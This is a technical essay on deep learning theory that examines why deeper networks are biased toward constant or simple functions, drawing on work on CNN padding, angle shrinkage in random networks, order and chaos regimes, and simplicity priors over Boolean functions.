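Given a plain grey input, a 5-layer network must therefore output the same value at all 64 pixels of the central block. The stroke of a handwritten 7 normally passes through that block, so the network can't output a constant 7. This doesn't explain why it copies its input instead. Greater depth makes a constant 7 both possible and likely.

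The 7-layer threshold is lower than the 14 layers in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' argument for linear networks because drawing from the border only requires each pixel to be within reach of its nearest edges. In their argument, information has to cross the full width of the image.

To produce a constant 7, a network needs the signal from the border to reach the middle of the image, but this is not sufficient. The signal can reach the middle in networks with between 7 and about 14 layers, yet they still produced rough copies or outlines. The network also needs layers to turn a faint border signal into the right brightness at each pixel. The upper half of the 20-layer network is long enough for the signal to reach the middle, since 10 layers reach 20 pixels. With the last 6 layers alone, the signal would not reach the central 4 × 4 block.

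How much of its available reach a network uses depends on training. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same small photograph at the top left or bottom right of a black image and tested whether networks could identify its position. A single layer with one 5 × 5 filter could do so perfectly. They then moved the photograph away from the padding by adding increasingly wide black borders. Networks with random convolutional weights succeeded only fairly close to the edge. Networks already trained on ordinary photographs succeeded at greater distances, and networks trained on the position task itself succeeded at the greatest distances.

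The same arithmetic may explain why Zhang and colleagues' 5-layer copier copied 112 × 112 images well but distorted 7 × 7 ones. The border affects only pixels within 10 pixels of it. About two thirds of the pixels in a 112 × 112 image are farther away than that, and there the shared filters simply copy. In a 7 × 7 image, every pixel is close enough to be affected by all four sides. The 28 × 28 training image had no such pixels, because its opposite sides are more than 20 pixels apart.

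### Larger filters and smaller images

If the effect depends on how far the border's influence spreads, larger filters should bias the network towards the constant 7, because they carry information further per layer. Zhang and colleagues trained 5-layer CNNs with filters from 5 × 5 up to 57 × 57. The outputs grew blurrier as the filters grew, and filters large enough to cover the whole image produced a strong bias towards the constant.

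Limited reach is consistent with larger filters strengthening the bias toward a constant output, but it doesn't explain how large they had to be. A 7 × 7 filter reaches 3 pixels per layer, so five layers reach 15 pixels, which is enough to cover the middle. If reach were the only obstacle, the constant could have appeared at that size, but the bias became strong only with far larger filters.

Zhang and colleagues have another explanation, based on their Theorem 2. A larger filter has more weights for the same training image to determine. A 29 × 29 filter has 841 weights, more than the image's 784 patches, so training no longer forces even a single layer to copy. But that result about one layer doesn't explain why a deeper network would learn a constant output rather than something else.

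Smaller training images also pushed CNNs of a given depth towards a constant output. Both explanations again predict this, because a smaller image provides fewer patches and its middle is closer to the border. With 5 × 5 filters, the border's effect reaches the middle of a 14-pixel image in 4 layers, compared with 7 for a 28-pixel image.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a related effect when they shrank the image inside the network. By their rule of thumb, a linear CNN needs more than 116,000 layers to memorise a 32 × 32 photograph at full size. But a 29-layer linear network memorised the photograph after reducing it to 4 × 4 after the first layer. When given random noise, this network returned a multiple of the photograph.

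Wrap-around padding would separate the two explanations because it removes the position cue without changing the number of patches or weights. A deep CNN trained this way on a single image of a 7 can't learn to output that same 7 for every input, so what it learned instead would show how strongly depth works against copying when a constant output isn't available.

The border can't fully explain why deep networks move towards a constant output, because fully connected networks do so too, and they don't need position cues. The border helps explain how a deep CNN can produce the same 7 for every input and why a shallow one can't, but not why training leads a deep network to that constant when it could also learn to copy.

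### Vanishing gradients

Vanishing gradients are an obvious possible cause. The gradient for an early layer contains a factor from every later layer. If each factor halves the gradient, passing back through 19 layers shrinks it by a factor of more than 500,000. The early layers would then stay close to their random starting weights and blur the input, and the later layers would have to fit the 7 without using the input.

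Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by measuring how far each layer's weights moved during training:

$$d(W^0, W^*) = \frac{\lVert W^0 - W^*\rVert}{\lVert W^0\rVert}$$

where W⁰ holds the layer's initial weights and W* its final ones. A value of 0.1 means that the weights moved by a tenth of their original size. In deeper CNNs the lower layers moved less, as the vanishing-gradient explanation predicts, but they did move, even in the 20-layer network. This agrees with the slightly clearer pictures around layer 8.

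The fully connected networks provide stronger evidence. In a ReLU network with 11 hidden layers, the lowest five layers barely changed during training, so vanishing gradients may well have contributed to the bias there. But the shift towards a constant output begins at three hidden layers, where the measurements show no sign of them. Vanishing gradients are therefore not necessary for the bias, at least in fully connected networks.

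The evidence for CNNs is less complete. The measure compares only the start and end of training, and a layer can change without becoming better at passing on the input. It also doesn't show how much change would have been enough. The deepest CNNs learned to copy when trained on 60,000 digits, which rules out a complete blockage but not a slow start in the lower layers.

A slow start in the earlier layers could matter a great deal with only one training image. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so it falls to zero in every layer once the output matches the 7. If the later layers learn to produce the 7 before the earlier ones pass on a usable version of the input, learning stops. With 60,000 different digits, no constant output can bring the error to zero, so the earlier layers keep changing. This would explain why the same architecture ignores its input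 in one case and copies it in the other. Testing this would require tracking each layer during training to see whether the 7 appears in the later layers while the earlier ones are still close to random.

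## Are deep networks nearly constant before training?

Fully connected ReLU networks with random weights get closer to a constant function as they get deeper. Two inputs that start at right angles are about 18° apart after 20 wide layers and about 5° apart after 100. But networks with other activation functions can push inputs apart instead, and training can separate inputs that have merged, so a nearly constant start doesn't determine what a deep network will learn.

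### How the angle shrinks

Treat two images as vectors with an angle θ between them. Each unit in a random layer multiplies both images by the same random weights and adds up the results. If the weights are Gaussian and there are no offsets, the two sums are Gaussian numbers with correlation cos θ. The ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. In a very wide layer, averages over the units match their expected values, and the new angle θ′ follows a fixed rule, which Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, use as their baseline:

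$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The first step from a right angle can be checked by hand. At 90° the two sums are independent. The ReLU of a standard Gaussian number has mean 1/√(2π), so the product of the two outputs has mean 1/(2π). The square of each output has mean 1/2. Dividing the first mean by the second gives cos θ′ = 1/π ≈ 0.318, or 71.4°. The angle shrinks because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives any two output vectors a shared positive component. Even opposite inputs, at 180°, come out at 90°.

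Repeating the rule gives these angles:

| Random layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 90° | 71.4° | 60.4° | 52.8° | 42.6° | 29.4° | 18.5° | 8.9° | 4.8° |

For small angles in radians, the rule is approximately θ′ = θ − θ²/(3π). Each layer therefore adds about 1/(3π) to 1/θ, so in deep networks the angle is about 3π (540°) divided by the depth. Doubling the depth from 50 to 100 layers nearly halves the angle.

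The size of the weights doesn't affect the angle between the two output vectors, because doubling every weight scales both vectors by the same factor. Like a linear network without offsets, such a network can't be exactly constant, and it is nearly constant only across images of equal magnitude. Random offsets would bring it closer to constant, since they add the same numbers to both images' sums.

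### What finite width adds

Real layers have a limited number of units, so their averages fluctuate around the expected values. For small angles and fairly wide layers, Jakub and Nica derive the approximation

$$\ln\sin^2\theta' \approx \ln\sin^2\theta - \frac{2}{3\pi}\theta - \frac{2}{n}$$

where n is the layer's width. The middle term on the right reproduces the 1/depth fall. The last one shrinks the angle by a further factor of about exp(−1/n) at every layer, however small the angle already is. Over many layers these factors multiply to exp(−Σ 1/n), with one term in the sum for each layer. At width 256 the extra shrinkage is 0.4% per layer, which comes to 11% over 30 layers and 63% over 256. The infinite-width rule therefore works well while a network is much wider than it is deep, and fails once depth and width are comparable.

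Random fluctuations don't cancel out across layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a simple example. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays the same, but one layer of each kind multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The distance therefore shrinks in most networks, while a few in which it grows a lot keep the average up. With n units per layer, the fluctuations have a relative size of about 1/√n. The typical shrinkage per layer depends on their square, so it is proportional to 1/n.

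Jakub and Nica checked their theory on 5,000 random networks of width 256, with two inputs 0.1 radians (5.7°) apart. After 30 layers, the infinite-width rule predicts an angle of 4.3°, while their approximation predicts a typical angle of about 3.8°. The angle varies between networks by more than the gap between these two predictions. Their variance formula predicts that about two thirds of such networks will end up between roughly 2.5° and 6°, whereas the infinite-width rule predicts no spread. A statistical test could not distinguish the simulated angles from the predicted distribution at layer 1 or layer 30.

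Zhang and colleagues' fully connected networks had 2,048 units per hidden layer, so the finite-width correction after nine layers is under half a percent. The angles in the table may not apply to their 20-layer CNNs. Jakub and Nica cite a study of convolutional networks in which the amount of merging depended on the kind of input.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

The merging is not a general property of depth. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied wide random networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every output between −1 and 1. They gave the weights variance σ_w²/n and the offsets variance σ_b². Within a few layers, the magnitude of each input's representation settles to a fixed value. After that, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by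 an average factor of

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big]$$

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q* is the settled mean square of the sums entering the units, and z is a standard Gaussian number. In words, χ₁ is the weight variance times the average squared slope.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime and all inputs eventually merge. At χ₁ = 0.8, 20 layers shrink a small squared distance to about 1% of its original value. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime and nearly identical inputs separate. At χ₁ = 1.2, the squared distance grows 38-fold over 20 layers, as long as it stays small. Larger weights push a tanh network towards chaos, and larger offsets tend to push it towards order.

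Poole and colleagues illustrated the difference by passing a circle of inputs through random networks. The circle contracted towards a point when the weights were small and became increasingly tangled when they were large. They also showed that in the chaotic regime the curve's curvature grows exponentially with depth. Adding depth to a chaotic network therefore makes it more sensitive to its input, so it is less simple by that measure and further from a constant.

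Chaotic networks still lose information about similarity. The correlation between any two distinct inputs settles at the same value below 1, however similar the inputs were. In a deep enough network, two slightly different pictures of a 7 would end up as far apart as a 7 and a shirt.

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* shows that for ReLU networks, the boundary between the regimes shrinks to a single setting, with no offsets and a weight variance of 2/n. The 2019 paper also proves that inputs still merge at this setting, but more slowly than exponentially. For tanh networks, χ₁ = 1 along a line of settings, but limited width shifts that line. Caesar calculates that a tanh network with 64 units per layer, started on the infinite-width boundary, typically shrinks squared distances between inputs by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. Slightly larger weights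 cancel the shrinkage. Residual connections, normalisation and modified activation functions can also slow the merging.

### Merging and trainability

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) asked how much a network can merge its inputs before training fails. They defined a depth scale ξ as the number of layers over which the gap between two inputs' correlation and its final value shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.72. In the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 4.5 layers at χ₁ = 0.8 and grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1.

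They then trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the initial weight variance. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 27 layers at χ₁ = 0.8. The limit was similar across datasets, optimisers and training times, although the theory doesn't explain why the multiple is six. Over six depth scales, the remaining difference between inputs shrinks by a factor of about 400. Networks can therefore learn even when their inputs have largely merged at the start of training, and the ones that trained successfully could fit every training example.

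Merging and vanishing gradients are hard to separate as causes of the failures, because χ₁ governs both. Gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic regime. Schoenholz and colleagues separated the two effects with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and can scramble the similarity between inputs while leaving the size of the gradients stable. Switching off just 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers, and ξ still predicted the limit. This is good evidence that training depends on preserving similarities between inputs as well as the size of the gradients, although the theory doesn't cover ReLU.

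The main evidence for ReLU networks comes from Jakub and Nica's *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023). They trained 45 fully connected architectures, with 2 to 50 hidden layers, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each architecture had ten runs per dataset, each for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) with Adam. They used only the layer widths to predict the final angle between two inputs that start at right angles. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy.

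The paper's results tables need some care, because many rows list one network's layer widths beside another's results. For example, a network with ten layers of 10 units has 8,840 weights on MNIST, but its row gives 79,020. Matching networks to results by their number of weights gives these MNIST accuracies:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | exp(−depth/width) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
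| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 30 | 30 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 30 | 15 | 0.14 | 31% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.37 | 24% |

The infinite-width rule predicts the same angle for all three 30-layer networks, so it can't explain the difference between 88% and 31%. The finite-width correction at least predicts a difference in the right direction. Narrow layers also have less capacity, but a five-layer network with layers of 15 and 30 units reached 91%, so capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The correction isn't either, because the 50-layer network has the same correction factor as the second 30-layer network and did far worse.

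One epoch of MNIST in batches of 100 is only 600 updates, too few to distinguish a network that learns slowly from one that would never learn. A deep network might catch up with more training or a different learning rate. The CIFAR-10 results are especially hard to interpret because no architecture averaged more than 37% accuracy. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether a deep network that eventually fits its training data computes a simpler function than a shallow one.

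Caesar's experiments compared activation functions at the same width of 64, though training lasted only two epochs. Going from 32 to 96 layers lowered the MNIST accuracy of ReLU networks with Kaiming initialisation from 91% to 49%. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 90% for tanh networks initialised near the boundary between order and chaos, where the initial weights kept the inputs apart.

### Why a nearly constant start doesn't fix the trained function

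Later weights can amplify the small difference between two nearly parallel representations. Suppose a network represents one image as (1, 0.05) and another as (1, −0.05), which are 5.7° apart. An output unit with weights (0, 20) cancels the large shared component and returns 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. Training can also change the earlier layers so that the representations move apart.

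The initial angle between two images' representations affects what the network learns most easily. When only the last layer of a ReLU network trains, on a single image of a 7, training also adds a share of the 7 to the output for an unseen image. If the two images have equal magnitude, that share is the cosine of the angle between their representations in the last hidden layer. For images that start at right angles, the infinite-width rule gives a share of 0.32 after one random layer (the 1/π of the earlier kernel calculation), 0.60 after three, 0.85 after nine and 0.95 after 20.

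These shares fit Zhang and colleagues' fully connected networks, whose tendency to output the 7 was visible with three hidden layers and strong with nine. The calculation is a simplification, because the researchers trained every layer and a random contribution from the initial weights remains in the output. But it shows how merging could lead to a constant output, since any update that produces the 7 for the training image also produces most of it for every other input.

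A second training image with a different target changes the outcome. If the two representations have equal magnitude and a correlation of 0.95, gradient descent on the last layer learns the average of the two targets at a rate proportional to 1.95 and their difference at a rate proportional to 0.05. The network still learns the difference, but takes 39 times as long. With only one image there is no difference to learn, so training stops once the shared component has produced the 7.

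*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) proves a related result for networks in which every layer trains. The result covers tanh-like networks initialized at a particular point on the boundary between order and chaos, in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth. In that limit, the neural tangent kernel for two inputs is exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's initial outputs for them. The similarity of those outputs therefore determines how quickly the network can learn to treat the two inputs differently. The proof assumes bounded, smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also describes a regime in which the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas the kernels of narrower networks can change.

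Classifiers can also start out nearly constant. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that an untrained network can assign every input to the same class, even without offsets. The bias depends on depth, the activation function, max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small region) and how the data is preprocessed. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), the bias is strong when the outputs vary more between random draws of the weights than between inputs to the same network. The random weights then determine which class is favoured, and to fit data with several classes, the network has to learn to assign most inputs to other classes.

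### How much of the start survives training

Whether traces of the initial weights remain after training depends on the training method. Under slow SGD, Das and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 26.5 percentage points between networks with small and large initial weights. Extending the runs from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged.

Larger steps combined with a penalty on large weights did help. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, Das and colleagues found a gap of 17.4 points with a penalty of 0.001, but only 0.3 points with a penalty of 0.01. They explain the pattern by how much regularisation accumulates during training. For a weight penalty, this amount is the penalty multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates used, and the gap closed once it was well above 1.

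A model with two weights shows why training with small steps preserves information about the starting weights. Suppose the model outputs abx and the target is x, so training must make ab = 1. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² fixed. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, while any start with equal positive weights ends at a = b = 1. Adding a weight penalty shrinks a² − b² toward zero over time. Both solutions compute the same function here, but in a larger network, solutions reached from different starting weights may compute different functions.

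Under slow SGD, the gap was slightly smaller for deeper residual networks than for nine layers, at 24.2 points with 56 layers and 20.4 with 110. The deeper networks increasingly failed to fit the training data when their initial weights were large, so their low accuracy is partly due to failed training.

These results are weaker evidence about nearly constant starts than they might seem, because all the main experiments used batch normalisation, which largely cancels the scale of the weights before it. Making the initial weights larger therefore barely changes the function the network computes at the start. It mostly changes how much a training step of a given size can alter the network. Testing whether a nearly constant start persists would require changing the initial function itself.

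Zhang and colleagues trained their single-image networks with no weight penalty and no randomness from choosing batches, which should help the networks keep their initial responses. In their one-layer linear network, training does not change the response to any image at right angles to the 7 it was trained on. This is not guaranteed in deep ReLU networks, because every update can affect how they respond to other images.

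## Do random parameters favour constant functions more as depth grows?

In networks that give a yes-or-no answer, random parameters often favour constant functions more as depth grows. In wide random ReLU networks and in a Boolean model with an exact solution, each added layer makes "always yes" and "always no" more likely. Large random weights weaken this preference in tanh networks, and extra depth seems to weaken it further. Constant functions can't fit training data that contain both answers, though, so the prior can influence a classifier trained on such data only through the relative probabilities it gives the other functions.

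A constant answer is also a weaker condition than the constant image in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If a network's raw output varies between 3 and 5, its answer is always yes, because the answer depends only on the output's sign.

### An exactly solvable machine

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) replaces the units of a network with random Boolean functions, each of which turns k true-or-false values into a single one. Each layer has k nodes, every node takes input from all k nodes below it, and a single node at the top gives the output. The depth n is the number of layers below the top node, so at depth 0 the output is one random function of the inputs.

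The truth table of such a function lists its output for each of the ℓ = 2^k inputs. With two arguments, the truth table has four entries, so there are 16 possible functions, and each node receives one of them with equal probability. At depth 1 there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to fill the three nodes, and 1,360 of them make the whole machine constant. The table gives the probability of each function, and of the two constants together.

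| Function of two arguments | How many | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true or always false | 2 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| One answer differs from the other three (AND, OR) | 8 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Two answers of each kind (copy one argument, XOR) | 6 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Both constants together | | 12.5% | 33.2% | 49.8% | 62.3% |

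To see where these numbers come from, insert a new layer of random functions next to the inputs. For each possible input, the new layer produces one of the ℓ combinations at random, and the old machine looks up its answer for that combination. The new truth table therefore consists of ℓ random draws, with replacement, from the old one. If the old table had i ones, the probability that the new one has j ones is

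$$A_{i\to j} = \binom{\ell}{j}\left(\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-j}.$$

These probabilities form Fink's transition matrix, and each multiplication by it adds one layer. A four-entry table with two ones becomes constant with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. A table with one 1 becomes constant with probability (3/4)⁴ + (1/4)⁴ ≈ 32%. A table that is already constant stays constant, because every draw gives the same value. Geneticists use the same rule to model how a gene variant takes over a small population, or disappears from it, by chance alone.

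Pairs of inputs give the speed of the process. A random layer sends two different inputs to the same combination with probability 1/ℓ, and after that no later layer can tell them apart. Two inputs therefore get different answers with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-2^{-k})^{n}.$$

Once the machine is fairly deep, each layer multiplies the total probability of the non-constant functions by 1 − 2^(−k), where k is the number of arguments. This probability falls by a quarter per layer with two arguments, but by only 1/256 with eight, so it then takes 177 layers to halve. With eight arguments the decline also starts late, because random changes take many layers to turn a table with about 128 ones out of 256 into one with none or all. According to the transition matrix, the two constants together reach 50% only at about 280 layers.

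Fink tested the theory on every two-argument machine up to depth 4, and on samples of two million machines for larger cases. In an earlier draft, *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026), the two constant functions of six arguments have a combined probability of about 0.2% at 9 layers, 11% at 27, 60% at 81 and 97% at 243.

These depths are a poor guide to real networks because inputs merge differently in Fink's machine. A random ReLU layer moves all inputs a little closer together. In Fink's machine, two inputs stay distinct until a layer happens to map both to the same output, and this is no more likely for inputs that differ in one bit than for inputs that differ in every bit. These coincidences are common only because each layer is as narrow as the input.

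### The preference among non-constant functions

Depth also changes the relative probabilities of the functions that aren't constant. At depth 0 most functions have about half ones in their truth tables, simply because most truth tables do. As layers accumulate, the random draws spread the number of ones out, until every number from 1 to ℓ − 1 is roughly equally likely. (Fink proves that the least likely number ends up with at least 63% of the probability of the most likely one.)

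Few functions have very few or very many ones in their truth tables. With three arguments, 8 functions have a single 1 and 70 have four. If each group has about the same total probability, a function from the small group is almost nine times as likely as one from the large group. With eight arguments, the ratio between functions with a single 1 and those with equal numbers of ones and zeros is about 10⁷³.

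In general, the probability of a function f with w ones approaches

$$P(f) \approx \frac{1}{(\ell+1)\binom{\ell}{w}} = 2^{-I(f)},$$

where I(f) is the number of bits needed to state how many ones the function has and then which of the functions with that many ones it is. For the AND of three arguments, I = log₂ 9 + log₂ 8 ≈ 6.2 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, which is what "exponentially biased towards simple functions" means.

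This spreading happens faster than the constants take over, so there is a range of depths, up to roughly 2^k layers, at which the machine is strongly biased towards simple functions but still often computes a non-constant one. At greater depths, the constants dominate.

The measure of simplicity is the weak point because it depends only on the number of ones. Copying one argument and computing the XOR of two both give two ones out of four, so they are equally likely at every depth. With eight arguments, "copy the first argument" has a very short description, but it has 128 ones and is as improbable as any patternless function with 128 ones. Fink conjectures that repeating irreversible rules produces a preference for simplicity in many other systems, but the exact result covers only this architecture.

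### Boolean functions from random networks

For real networks, researchers have to estimate the prior by drawing random parameters and recording which function each draw gives. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. The network's truth table has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

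Some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives about 1.1% for the most common one. The researchers infer that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but only about ten of these are directly observable with ten billion draws, and the rest are extrapolated from the curve.

Their main complexity measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, counts the distinct chunks a compression algorithm needs to build the 128 answers. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Other measures gave similar results, including the length of the shortest logical formula they could find and the share of inputs whose answer changes when one bit flips. Their theoretical argument is weaker than the sampling. It gives an upper limit on a function's probability that falls exponentially with its complexity, but such a limit can't show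 that a network has any bias.

They also varied the depth, with a million draws for each network. Going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, probably because a network without hidden layers can't compute many of them (XOR, for instance). Going from two hidden layers to eight moved the distribution back towards simpler functions. Depth can therefore add complexity until the network can express nearly every function, and then push the prior towards simplicity.

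Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a more precise result about depth. Their measure is the entropy of the truth table. If a fraction p of the answers are 1, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. Like Fink's measure, it depends only on the number of ones.

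A network with no hidden layers and no offset favours low entropy. Suppose it has two inputs with weights of size 2 and 1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. The weights (2, 1) give three ones in the truth table, (2, −1) gives two, (−2, 1) gives one and (−2, −1) gives none. The four choices of sign are equally likely, so the four counts are too. Mingard and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of inputs, as long as the distribution of the weights is symmetric in sign. A single random layer therefore already has the even spread over counts that Fink's machines approach only with depth.

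In infinitely wide networks without offsets, each added ReLU layer provably lowers the average entropy unless all inputs are already perfectly correlated. The result also holds at every depth with large enough random offsets, and in deep enough networks with small ones. Extra linear layers have no effect. In sampled networks with seven inputs, the probability of "always 0" approached one half as the number of ReLU layers grew.

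The shrinking angles between inputs explain the result. In a wide random network, two inputs whose final hidden representations are separated by an angle θ receive opposite answers with probability θ/180°. For inputs that start at right angles, that probability falls from 50% with no hidden layers to 16% after ten and 2.7% after 100. Every ReLU layer reduces this probability for every pair whose angle isn't already zero, so on average the answers become less evenly split. But the probability falls only in proportion to 1/depth, whereas in Fink's machine it falls exponentially.

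Depth has much less effect on inputs that are already close together. De Palma and colleagues showed that, in a very wide random network reading strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different answer is on average about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi F'(1)\ln n}}$$

bit flips away. Here F′(1) describes how quickly the network separates very similar inputs. For a ReLU network without offsets it equals 1 at every depth, so to leading order extra layers don't move the nearest change of answer any further away. At 784 bits the distance is about 4.3 flips, compared with a single flip for a function chosen uniformly at random. If the flips are random instead of well chosen, the answer changes after about n/3 of them, or roughly 260.

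Depth matters again when the offsets are random. If the weights have variance 2/n, where n is the number of values entering the layer, and the offsets have variance 1, De Palma and colleagues' formulas give F′(1) = 2/(L + 3) for L hidden layers. This predicts that going from 2 hidden layers to 20 roughly doubles the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Their experiments used only two hidden layers and no offsets, so they don't test this prediction.

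### Where the bias fades

Tanh networks have ordered and chaotic regimes, which can be used to vary the strength of the prior's bias. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) sampled ten-layer tanh networks with seven Boolean inputs at a range of weight scales. At a scale of 1, the prior resembled a ReLU network's, but at a scale of 8, deep in the chaotic regime, most sampled networks computed complex functions. Changing the weight scale of a ReLU network had almost no effect.

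Even at the larger scale, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers found at a scale of 1. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions dominate because there are so many more of them.

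They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with larger initial weights made many more mistakes. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

In a similar experiment on images, the researchers also varied depth. They trained fully connected tanh networks of three depths on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, until the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error rose with both the weight scale and the number of layers. The researchers attribute this to depth pushing the networks further into the chaotic regime, where the prior favours more complex functions. But they estimated the prior over image labels only for ten-layer networks, so the evidence that depth acts through the prior is indirect.

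### What training data leave of the prior

Bayes' rule shows what would happen if training simply picked a random set of parameters that fits the data. Let S be the training set and P(f) the prior probability of a function f. Then

$$P(f\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

If the function must fit every example, P(S | f) is 1 for functions that fit them all and 0 for the rest. P(S) is then the total prior probability of the functions that fit. In this account, training sets the probability of every function that misses an example to zero and rescales the others, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged.

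Suppose that, in the data for Fink's machine with two arguments, the output is true when both arguments are true and false when both are false. These data rule out both constant functions, even though the constants hold 62.3% of the prior at depth 3. Four functions remain: AND, OR, "copy a" and "copy b".

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Very deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, after training | 25.0% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
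| OR, after training | 25.0% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Copy a, after training | 25.0% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Copy b, after training | 25.0% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Chance that a random machine fits the data | 25.0% | 18.8% | 10.5% | close to 0 |

Beyond the first few layers, adding depth hardly changes what the trained network computes. Constant functions keep gaining probability, but the probabilities of the other functions all shrink by nearly the same factor, and training then rules out the constant functions. The remaining prior mildly favours functions that give most inputs the same answer.

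In the single-image experiment, a constant output can fit the training data, so the prior's bias towards constant functions can affect what the network learns. It can't have the same effect on a classifier that fits examples from several classes, because that classifier has to give different outputs for different classes.

Depth still has a cost on this picture, because fewer random draws fit the data. Valle-Pérez and colleagues use P(S) to limit the expected error ε on new inputs. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

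$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The limit is lower when the data have a higher prior probability, P(S). Moving prior probability onto constant functions that don't fit the data lowers P(S), which weakens the guarantee even if the relative probabilities of the other functions stay the same.

The researchers calculated the limit for networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two groups of classes. For a four-layer CNN, it was 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the actual error was 32.0%. The MNIST limit implies that a random network would label all 10,000 images correctly with a probability of very roughly e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, far higher than the probability of about e⁻⁶⁹³¹ for coin flips.

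### Prior or optimiser?

Bayes' rule describes trained networks only if gradient descent finds functions in rough proportion to their prior probability. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that it does, because simple functions occupy far larger regions of parameter space and so are easier to find. They think the prior explains most of generalisation and the optimiser accounts for differences of a few percentage points. They also cite a competing suggestion from Arpit and colleagues that networks learn simple patterns first and that SGD may cause the preference for simplicity.

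To test their view, they trained the seven-input network many times on 118 of the 128 possible inputs and counted how often it reached each function. They compared these frequencies with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, using the infinite-width approximation to calculate the prior. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, both for Adam and for a version of SGD that selects badly fitted examples more often.

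This test is favourable in several ways. Plain SGD is missing because it didn't reach zero error. With only ten inputs left open, just 1,024 functions fit each training set, far fewer than in any image task. The agreement was much worse when the researchers assumed a smaller spread of weights in the prior. In their image experiments, the weights SGD produced had about a tenth of the variance the calculation assumed, and using the measured values pushed the error limits above 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that SGD may be finding better solutions than the prior alone predicts.

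The tanh experiments seem to offer stronger evidence, since generalisation changed when the prior did, but the weight scale sets the starting point of training as well as the prior. In Das and colleagues' slow SGD runs, the initial scale affected test accuracy even though it barely changed the initial function. The poor results at a scale of 8 could therefore come partly from how training proceeds.

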